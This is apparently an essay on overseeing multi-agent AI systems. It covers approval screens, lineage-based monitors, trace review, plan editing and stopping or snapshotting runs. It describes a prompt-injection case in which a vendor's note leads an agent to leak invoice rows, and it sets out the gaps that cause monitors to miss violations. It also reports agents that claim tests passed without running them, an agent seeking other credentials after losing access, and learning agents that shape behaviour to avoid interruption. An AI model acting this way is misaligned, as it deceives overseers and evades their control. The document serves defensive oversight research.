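If nobody catches the faulty price early, it reaches the payment gate in a request to charge 2,000 cards. An ordinary approval prompt would show the action, the service and the number of cards. All of these would look right, because the billing agent has permission to make charges and the people on the list are the firm's customers. The request is wrong because 400 of the amounts come from one bad entry in the price table, and the firm said in its brief that what customers pay must not change. A reviewer who sees neither the table nor the brief has no reason to refuse.

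### When every step is allowed

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the term "cumulative authorisation failure" for cases where an action the agent may take completes a workflow the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can't see the violation in the request itself, as they could with a local violation such as a transfer to a banned recipient.

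The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions. An intake agent finds four. Three other agents then remove one each. The first corrects an address, the second matches an unexplained loss to a claim already on file, and the third judges a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. The final step counts one exception and does not escalate. Any one of these removals alone would have left three exceptions, enough to escalate, so no single agent caused the failure. The paper reports no experiment, but its example shows why more accurate checks on each step would not have helped.

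Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give a short proof that a check limited to what one agent in a team knows can misjudge that agent's steps. Suppose two runs look identical to a marketing agent, but in one of them the text it wants to publish comes from a secret project and must not be published. A check that uses only the information the marketing agent has must give the same answer in both runs, so it is wrong in one of them. On the paper's benchmark, eight frontier models broke rules of this kind in 14% to 98% of risky cases.

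### A record of what came from what

To connect a charge with the contract behind it, the system needs a record of lineage, which shows which outputs the agents built from which inputs. In the design of Hossain and colleagues, a trusted recorder captures each tool call as it runs, with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description. The system turns these events into a graph whose links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". When an agent reads items z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new item z′, the new item inherits the ancestry of them all:

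L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the recorded ancestry of z. In the billing job, the charges therefore have the old contracts in their ancestry, by way of the customer records and the price table, even though the billing agent never opened a contract. The rule is deliberately cautious, since an agent may read a file without using it.

Lineage also survives rewording. Wu and Gong show how a note about a bug in the secret "Project Titan" could become "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A search for the project's name would then miss the note, but its lineage would still lead back to the project.

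A chronological log doesn't show which steps depend on which, because an entry need not depend on the one before it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes links by their origin. The surrounding software can record some links directly, and a person or model can infer others afterwards. The weakest are those the agent declares itself, such as a citation, which may not support the claim beside it. The survey found little reporting of protection against later changes to the record. Such protection matters most when several organisations share a run. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign its own part of the record, but a signature proves only that the participant vouches for that part, not that the recorded action happened.

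Lineage shows where a charge came from, but not whether an agent read the source correctly. The faulty price has a valid lineage that leads back to real contracts. Kurady and colleagues would therefore recompute the quantity that matters from the original records instead of trusting the agents' version. Ordinary software could compare the new charges with last year's invoices. But a language model that has to reread untidy contracts may repeat the mapping agent's mistake. Recomputing is also impossible if an agent has deleted the records it depends on.

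### Allowed, violation or unknown

Before a consequential action, the monitor built by Hossain's team works out the combined effect of the action and the relevant history, and compares it with the user's policy. It returns one of three verdicts:

- Unknown: the lineage needed to judge the action is incomplete.
- Violation: the lineage is complete, and the effect breaks the policy.
- Allowed: the lineage is complete, and the effect does not break the policy.

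The monitor first checks whether the evidence is complete, so it never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety. In the billing job, some charges would be unknown if the mapping agent had taken prices from a spreadsheet that the recorder could not observe. The reviewer would then know what to look for, which they would not learn from a general warning about large payments.

### The study of consequence-based approval

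In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported testing whether people decide better when the interface assembles this evidence for them. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on violations, for 960 decisions in all. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

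| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's original restriction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
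| Assembled consequence | The same facts as the full log, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface quotes the user's restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it states that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer that material to the auditor. This statement links to the recorded events that support it. The reviewer decides whether sending the file would break the restriction.

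The poor result for the ordinary prompt fits other evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the set-up. Real prompts can also leave out an action's effect entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 user reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, someone who approves a short command to run a script is also approving everything the script does.

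Most of the improvement in the November study came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were lower still when the facts were also organised, at 29 out of 120 compared with 39, but this difference is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

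Showing people the assembled consequence instead of the full log did not help when a violation came from a dependency across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests either way. The group is small, but the billing charge belongs in it because the error passes from the price table through the customer records to the charges. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that reviewers may need to see the derivation step by step.

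Half the requests in the study were malicious, whereas a reviewer at a firm might see one unsafe request in a hundred. If reviewers at the firm behaved exactly as participants did when shown the assembled consequence, then out of 1,000 requests they would refuse about 140 legitimate ones and seven or eight of the ten unsafe ones. In practice they would probably start approving more requests of both kinds, especially with many agents to watch. The study also included only correct statements of the consequence, so its results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

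### What the monitor caught by itself

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers. Two small open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, worked through 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching legitimate ones, five times each. In one setting the system approved every request, and in the other it blocked violations and unknowns.

| Agent | Monitor blocks | Unsafe effects carried out, of 120 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 120 |
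|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 7 | 106 |

In a further test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor raised 107 correct alerts, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate requests. It found 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. The detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 60% without lineage links, to 20% without any memory of earlier steps, and to 37.5% without the comparison with the user's own policy. Removing that comparison also more than doubled the false alerts.

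These results suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending the unknowns to a person, as Hossain and colleagues propose. But the results depend on a complete record. When the recorder missed some events, the monitor caught only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77%. The 120 violations were also five variants each of the same 24 scenarios, so the test was less varied than the total suggests.

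### People checking traces in Magentic-UI

A reviewer often has to judge finished work from its trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising agents that use a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience of agents.

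In the first study, people used the existing interface, which lists every step with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent's most common error, which happened six times, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. People found the list of steps long and repetitive, and several checked only the final result.

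The second study compared three ways to condense a trace. "Flowchart" showed the agent's actions as a diagram. "Citation" explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Design | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
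| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each design was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed little more than an overview of the plan, and when a plan is sound, an overview can hide a mistake in carrying it out.

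For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. People who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the original interface. But participants judged only 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 with the original. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the original. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, and the intervals for both speed and accuracy include the possibility of no effect.

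The ticks probably explain part of the false confidence. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. The links let people quickly check the evidence the agent had used, but did not reveal sources it had never opened. Participants often checked the arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere.

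In the November study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the assembled consequence than with the full log. The assembled consequence had no ticks, and its facts came from a recorder instead of the agent. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that these features explain their different results, but the finding is a good reason to leave an agent's opinion of its own work off an approval screen.

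### A check that could fail

A thorough check is not enough if it would give the same result whether or not the work is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a plausible defect with no visible failure. They fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

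In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, people went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

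For the billing charge, last year's invoices provide a test of this kind, but the price table does not.

### Summary or full trace

Few people can read a whole trace, so someone or something has to choose what they see, and often the agent does. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and ended with a report that made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

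A useful summary leaves out most actions, so which actions it omits matters more than how many. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not estimate how common false claims were, because the model they used to judge claims disagreed too often with human coders. They advise linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking claims that have no such action. If the migration agent reported that it had verified all prices, the link would show that it had compared them only with the price table.

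An accurate summary can still mislead. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models condense company filings to about 4% of their length. The share of facts that put the headline figures in context, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% to 9%. Other models then made a different investment judgement from the summary than from the original in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they reread the original. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed judgements, about twice as many as adding the same number of other facts. People might respond differently from these models, but they can't consider caveats that the summary leaves out if it is all they see.

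The loss grows when agents summarise each other's summaries. In another of Kurady and colleagues' insurance examples, an application contains five facts that matter to the decision. Three agents condense it in turn, each accurately enough, but the underwriter receives only one of the five. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that after several rounds of compression, part of a restriction had weakened or disappeared in 97% of 72 cases. Summaries that kept a fixed set of fields reduced this rate to 28%, and directly passing on the restriction reduced it to zero.

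Writing each summary from the original record avoids much of this loss. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had a chain of agents play games with hidden rules, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When agents wrote their notes from the record of every earlier round, instead of only the previous note and their own round, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the lost learning in the worst-affected games.

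The full trace should therefore stay available, but reviewers need more than the trace alone. Even people who read traces closely can disagree about them. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators who judged whether agents had really verified their work agreed only modestly beyond chance (kappa = 0.29).

### The screen for the billing charge

For the billing job, software could assemble a short screen from the recorded events and the firm's own documents:

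| What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| No customer should pay more or less than before | The firm's original brief, quoted exactly |
| Charge 2,000 cards, including 400 at 240 dollars a month | The request waiting at the gate |
| Those 400 customers would pay 2,880 dollars a year, and paid 240 last year | The price table and last year's invoices |
| One customer from each plan, with invoice, contract, table entry, record and charge side by side | The lineage record and the original files |
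| Any charge whose source is missing | The recorder |

The approval must then apply to exactly this list of charges. The fourth row lets the reviewer follow the chain one link at a time, which deals with the weakness the November study found.

It also gives the reviewer better examples than a random sample would. If 400 of the 2,000 charges were wrong, ten random charges would miss the error about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the faulty plan had only 20 customers, they would miss it about 90% of the time. Checking one customer per plan always covers the faulty plan, however small it is, because everyone on a plan shares the same table entry. The reviewer would still need a few random records to have a chance of finding a mistake that affects individual customers.

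## Changing course during a run: editing the plan, pausing and stopping

A reviewer who sees that 400 customers are about to pay twelve times the correct price can refuse the charges. But the wrong price is still in the table, the customer records and the draft emails, and the agents will keep using it until someone changes the course of the run.

### From an answer to a full stop

The table lists the main ways to intervene, from the mildest to the strongest.

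| Intervention | What the person changes | What no longer holds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | One agent's information | That agent's guesses and the work based on them | Other agents never receive the answer |
| Edit the plan | The parts, their order or who does them | Work on the parts that changed | A later part waits for an input that no agent now produces |
| Edit a message and replay from it | The message and the agents' state since then | Everything the agents did after the message | Outside effects remain, and the replay may take another path |
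| Replace an agent's output | One result, such as the price table | Everything built on the old result | The agent regenerates its own version |
| Pause one agent | That agent's activity | The timing other agents rely on | The orchestrator gives the work to another agent |
| Pause all agents | All new activity | Approvals and facts that expire during the pause | Tool calls already under way continue |
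| Withdraw credentials | The power to act on outside systems | Every planned outside action | An agent looks for another credential |
| End the run | Everything not yet done | The plan | Half-finished work has no agent to complete or undo it |

Even a mild intervention, such as answering a question, can do harm if it reaches only one agent. Suppose the notice agent asks whether 240 dollars is a monthly or a yearly price. Someone answers that it is yearly, and the agent writes correct emails. But the billing agent never sees the answer and still charges customers 240 dollars a month. Anyone who checks only the emails will think the problem is solved.

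Steering often starts with such questions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. Users can also edit a whole plan before the work begins and intervene while it runs. But Anthropic acknowledges that steering is harder when subagents work in parallel, because users can no longer follow the work as a single thread.

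### Why a change must reach everything built on the old state

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, discusses this problem as "mid-trace steerability". A system is steerable if a supervisor can inspect a partly finished run, intervene at a chosen point and have the change carry through sensibly to the rest. The supervisor needs to know which earlier decision led to the present state and which later decisions the change will invalidate. An intervention in the wrong place may have no lasting effect because the system reverts to its old course, or it may do harm because downstream agents continue to work from outdated assumptions.

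A lineage record helps with the second part. If L(z) is the recorded ancestry of an item z, then a change to item x puts in doubt

D(x) = {z : x ∈ L(z)},

which is everything with x in its ancestry. For the faulty price entry, D(x) contains 400 customer records, 400 draft emails, 400 prepared charges and the migration agent's report that the prices match. If the recorder tracks whole files instead of entries, D(x) covers all 2,000 customers, and someone has to work out which of them the error affects.

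The contexts of agents that have read the old price belong in D(x) too.

Zhang's survey collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found none that trains agents to be steerable in this way. The collection is selective, so such work may still exist. The need for it is growing as systems get larger. The survey cites Kimi K2.6, which reportedly uses up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, far too many for a supervisor to trace by reading messages.

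### Editing the plan

A plan is easier to edit safely if it shows which parts depend on which. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a prototype called AMBIPOM that displays the plan as a graph. Each node is a task for one agent, and each arrow carries one task's output to another. The paper describes every edit along three axes:

- Mode: the person describes the change in words and a language model revises the plan, or the person edits the graph directly.
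- Scope: the change applies to the whole plan or to a selected part.
- Level: the person makes single edits, such as adding a task, or compound ones, such as merging several tasks or splitting one.

Thirteen people from one research laboratory repaired faulty plans using AMBIPOM and a basic version that allowed only single edits to the graph and feedback in words on the whole plan. They produced slightly better plans with the basic version, but AMBIPOM's extra functions made the work easier. Compound edits took less mental effort, and feedback on a selected part of the plan needed fewer rounds of conversation.

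Participants usually described broad changes to the model and then fixed the details by hand. Ten of the 13 inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. In 169 of 178 written messages, participants told the model what to do instead of describing what was wrong. They trusted the model's compound edits more as the session went on, but they also checked less as they tired. Late in the session, they accepted results that merely looked plausible.

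He and colleagues then tested how well models carry out such instructions. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in 1,150 ways and wrote an instruction for repairing each one. They also ran the repaired mathematics plans and checked the answers. The table shows how often the answers were right, counting only repairs that fitted back into the plan.

| Repair needed | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model sees and rewrites one part | Model sees the whole plan, rewrites one part | Model lists edits to the plan |
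|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing task | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Correct a task's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Assign another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive tasks | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel tasks | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |

Local repair worked when the task's inputs and outputs stayed the same, such as when someone corrected a description. It mostly failed when the repair changed what other tasks received. The model had to keep the selected part's connections to the rest of the plan fixed, so it could not change the other tasks to match.

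Participants in the user study thought it was risky to have the model rewrite the whole plan, but in the benchmark this left at least 97% of the other tasks unchanged on average. That is reassuring before a run begins, but during a run, a 3% rate would alter three tasks in a plan of 100, possibly ones the agents have already carried out. A sensible compromise is to let the model revise the whole plan and have ordinary software list every change for a person to check before work resumes.

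The percentages are probably out of date because the planner was GPT-4o. The damage to the plans was also artificial. The weakness of local repair seems likely to last longer, because local repair restricts which tasks even a better model can change.

### Editing a message and replaying from it

Sometimes the plan is sound but an agent gives a bad instruction while carrying it out. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, an early tool for this problem. It saves every agent's state before each message, so a developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The tool keeps the original run for comparison.

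The study used two failed Magentic-One runs, one with 71 messages and one with 90. In one run, the agents had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in the 1977 season. In the first part, six people looked for the errors, using AGDebugger for one run and a plain log viewer for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten minutes reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with both tools, but five of the six preferred AGDebugger.

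In the second part, eight other people received the list of errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight succeeded, and both had edited messages near the beginning. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it.

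Late edits often had no visible effect, perhaps because the agents were also influenced by all the earlier messages in their contexts. One participant eventually wrote in capitals that the agent should not summarise the page. Others gave the browsing agent several tasks at once, although it could handle only one per instruction.

Two successes are weak evidence that early edits work better. The study also did not compare edited replays with unedited ones, which can differ from the original run by chance. Today's models may follow late corrections better than those in the study. Still, the result fits the finding that most faults begin early in a run, since a later edit leaves the fault in place.

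The tool restores the agents' state only approximately. The browsing agent returns to the same page and scroll position, but not to the same state of the website. This is good enough for finding out why a run failed, but would not be for repeating a payment.

### How far back to go

Going back further gives a correction more room to work, but it also discards more. Zhai and colleagues derive a rule for this choice when a user changes the instructions during a run. Suppose the agent has taken n steps and returns to the state after step k. The cost is

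cost(k) = compensation for steps k + 1 to n + work discarded from steps k + 1 to n.

They assume that neither term gets smaller as the agent goes further back. The agent must still go back past every action that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot be exactly undone. The best point to return to is therefore just before the earliest such action. In their system, a language model scans the run for that action. The system then undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, cuts back the agent's context and makes a new plan.

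The rule was tested in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
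| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as a restart and discarded far fewer actions, but it used 17% more tokens. Its advantage over carrying on depended on how the user changed the task. The two methods scored almost the same when the user added a requirement (3.60 and 3.63), but returning scored 2.72 and carrying on 1.92 when the user narrowed the task. With GPT-4o-mini, the overall advantage almost disappeared.

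The test suits the rule unusually well. Every new instruction contradicted an action the agent had already taken, and the average of 0.78 discarded actions suggests that the instruction usually arrived right after it. If the agent had taken 700 other actions before the instruction arrived, the rule would have undone or compensated for every one that changed anything, including those the instruction did not affect.

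The rule also needs care when the problem is an error. Zhai and colleagues designed it for users who change their minds, and it covers only conflicting actions that cannot be exactly undone. Someone correcting an error has to go back to where the fault entered, which here is the faulty price entry. Because that entry can be exactly undone, following the rule would mean going back to the first wrong email and leaving the entry in the table, unless the new plan happened to correct it.

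### Why several agents are harder to stop than one

Stopping even a single agent is harder than it looks. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a 2026 paper on the software that surrounds a model, a true stop requires that no new tool or model call starts, open approval requests close, helper agents stop, and the model later receives an accurate account of what happened. In the paper's own test system, a user interrupted a 30-second command. The screen immediately showed that the work had been aborted, but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its outside effect.

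Stopping several agents also requires handling messages in transit. The orchestrator may stop while its last instruction is still on the way to a worker, which then starts a new task. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions of common agent frameworks. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue after someone cancels the job. AutoGen lets the current message finish. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, has no command that cancels all tasks at once and does not guarantee that cancelling a single task will succeed.

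Agents may also undo the effect of a stop by reassigning work. If someone pauses only the notice agent, the orchestrator may treat its failure to respond as a crash and give the emails to another agent. The supervisor should therefore stop the orchestrator first or tell it that the pause is deliberate.

Withdrawing credentials is the surest way to prevent new outside actions, if one component holds them all. But an email service may still send messages it has already accepted. An agent that loses access may also look for another way to get it, as the agent in the PocketOS incident did when it had a credential problem. Restoring a snapshot must not bring back withdrawn permissions. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that removes withdrawn and expired permissions when it starts a new branch from a snapshot.

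A workable order is:

1. Close the component that holds the credentials.
2. Stop the orchestrator from assigning or reassigning work.
3. Stop the workers, and wait for calls under way to finish or time out.
4. Ask each outside service what it actually did.

This order can still leave the job in a bad state. If someone stops the billing run halfway through the switch-over, some customers may have active accounts on both systems and receive two bills. The EU's AI Act requires that a stop bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that whether an agent system has reached a safe state depends on where someone stopped it and what survived at each step. None of the legal instruments it surveys provides for a halt at several places at once. A firm can mark the points in the plan where a pause leaves nothing half done, and use an immediate stop between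 them only when continuing would do more harm.

### Recording a consistent snapshot

To resume a paused run, the firm needs a snapshot in which the agents' states are consistent with each other. Suppose the system saves the orchestrator's state just before it assigns a batch of emails, and the notice agent's state just after it receives the batch. On resuming, the notice agent already has the batch, but the orchestrator still has it on its list and assigns it again. If the system instead saves the orchestrator's state after it sends the assignment and the notice agent's state before the assignment arrives, the batch is lost unless the system also saves the message.

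In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, gave what has become the standard solution. It lets the processes keep working while they record their states. The processes exchange messages over one-way channels, and the algorithm adds a special message, the marker:

1. One process records its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its outgoing channels before any further messages.
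3. On each of its other incoming channels, the process records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its state, until a marker arrives there too. These messages were in transit.
4. When every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, the recording is complete and the system can collect the pieces.

Suppose the sender had sent n messages on a channel when it recorded its state, and the receiver had received m when it recorded its own. A consistent snapshot requires n ≥ m, because a message can't be received before it is sent. The snapshot stores messages m + 1 to n as in transit. The marker guarantees both properties because the sender sends it directly after message n.

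The recorded state is a valid place to resume, even though the system may never have been in that state at any single moment. The system could have reached it from the state in which the recording began, and could have gone on from it to the state in which the recording ended. The snapshot can also confirm that the work has stopped. If it shows every agent idle and no message in transit, the work had ended by the time the recording finished. Checking only that the agents are idle is not enough, since a message in transit could start one of them again.

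Language-model agents and the services they use do not fully meet the algorithm's assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Processes share no memory | Agents share files, so the file store has to take part as a process of its own |
| Channels lose nothing and keep messages in order | Some message services lose or reorder messages |
| Each process records its state in one indivisible step | An agent may be in the middle of a model or tool call |
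| The set of processes is fixed | The orchestrator may create agents during the recording |
| Every process follows the marker rules | Payment and email services do not |

Engineers can work around some of these problems. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) cites versions of the algorithm for channels that reorder messages, and an agent can record its state between calls. The outside services are the main obstacle because the firm can't record or restore their full state. For this reason, *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which models how agent systems save and restore their state, leaves mailboxes, payment systems and other people's databases out of the snapshot.

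Many firms can avoid the algorithm. If all messages pass through one program, as in AutoGen, the operator can pause the queue, let each agent finish its current message, and then save the agents, the queue and the shared files together. Markers are useful when the agents run on separate systems and nobody can pause them all.

A consistent snapshot can still contain mistakes. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a document that failed validation and a plan with outdated assumptions. A consistent snapshot of the billing job would preserve the wrong price in every file.

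### Agents that learn from interruptions

Interrupting agents that learn from experience can also change how they behave later. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but does not dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps Adam from braking. Adam's car still obeys Adam, but Adam no longer brakes when it is needed.

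The paper calls a group of learners safely interruptible if two conditions hold. Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every situation again and again. They also must not affect what an agent learns from a given experience. If Q stands for the agents' current estimates of how good each action is, s for the situation, a for the action and θ for the probability of obeying an interruption, the second condition is

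P(new estimate | Q, s, a, θ) = P(new estimate | Q, s, a).

Under suitable learning rules, agents that observe everyone's actions meet both conditions, but agents that observe only their own may not. In the paper's counterexample, two agents earn a reward when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. It chooses 0 only when it ignores the interruption and explores, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2, where ε is its exploration rate. How often the first agent is rewarded for choosing 0 therefore depends on how often someone interrupts the second. The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted and exclude those moments from learning.

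The proofs cover simple learners that keep their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The agents in the billing job do not retrain themselves during a run, so the theory does not apply to stopping them. It becomes relevant if a developer later trains models on traces that contain interruptions. Marking the interrupted steps so that they can be removed before training would be a sensible precaution, but the theorem does not guarantee that removing them is enough.

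### Stopping after 800 emails

Suppose a reviewer approved the emails without noticing the wrong price, and the notice agent is sending them in batches of 100. A customer calls to ask why the price is twelve times higher, and someone at the firm stops the run. By then the switch-over is complete, but no agent has charged a card and the old records still exist.

The notice agent's log shows 700 emails sent, because the stop came before the email service confirmed the eighth batch. The service's own log shows 800. If the firm resumed from the agent's log, 100 customers would get the email twice, so it has to resume from the service's log.

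If the emails went out in random order, about a fifth of the 800 contain the wrong price. The customers then fall into four groups:

| Customers | Approximate number | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, have the email | 160 | Send a correction |
| Wrong price, no email yet | 240 | Write a new email and send it |
| Right price, have the email | 640 | Nothing |
| Right price, no email yet | 960 | Send the existing draft |

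The firm needs the actual list of who was emailed. If the notice agent worked through the plans one after another, the 800 emails could have gone to all 400 affected customers or to none of them.

Treating the groups separately takes about 1,360 more emails. Retracting all 800 and starting again would take 2,800 and confuse 640 customers whose first email was correct. The earliest-conflict rule would do no better than starting again here, because it would go back to before the first batch, which almost certainly contains a wrong price.

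Before anything resumes, the correction has to reach everything built on the faulty entry:

1. A person corrects the price table and checks the other entries against the old contracts.
2. The migration agent updates the 400 affected customer records.
3. Ordinary software deletes the 240 wrong drafts and the 400 wrong charges, so that no agent can pick them up from a queue.
4. The orchestrator's plan loses the note that the prices match and gains the list of customers who already have an email.
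5. The firm replaces the notice and billing agents with fresh ones that have never read the old price. They start from the corrected table and that list.

Restoring a snapshot from before the first email would be a poor substitute for the last two steps, because it would bring back the wrong price and a plan with 2,000 emails still to send.

The new drafts and charges then need a new approval. The firm should also restart the waiting period before it bills the 160 customers who receive a correction, since they had no chance to object to the right price until the correction reached them.

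## How many agents one person can oversee

If the person who stopped the billing run had also been watching four other jobs, the customer's call might have waited ten minutes while the notice agent kept sending wrong prices. Human attention is limited, so a firm needs to estimate how many agents one person can oversee before it decides how many to run.

### The fan-out estimate

Research on supervising robots offers a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The estimate is

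fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 5 minutes, the person can deal with four other agents before returning to the first. The fan-out is therefore 20/5 + 1 = 5, and overseeing five agents takes all of the person's attention.

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that do not depend on each other. Fan-out depends on the required standard of work as well as on the person, because a manager who tolerates worse performance gets a longer neglect time and therefore a larger fan-out.

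One test for a mixed team is whether each agent's neglect time, the time it can work alone, is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose three agents can work alone for 40 minutes and a fourth for only 10, and each interaction takes 5 minutes. The fourth fails the test because the other three need 15 minutes. The team would pass if the test used the average neglect time of 32.5 minutes. But the test is stricter than necessary, since the person could return to the fourth agent after every two interactions with the others.

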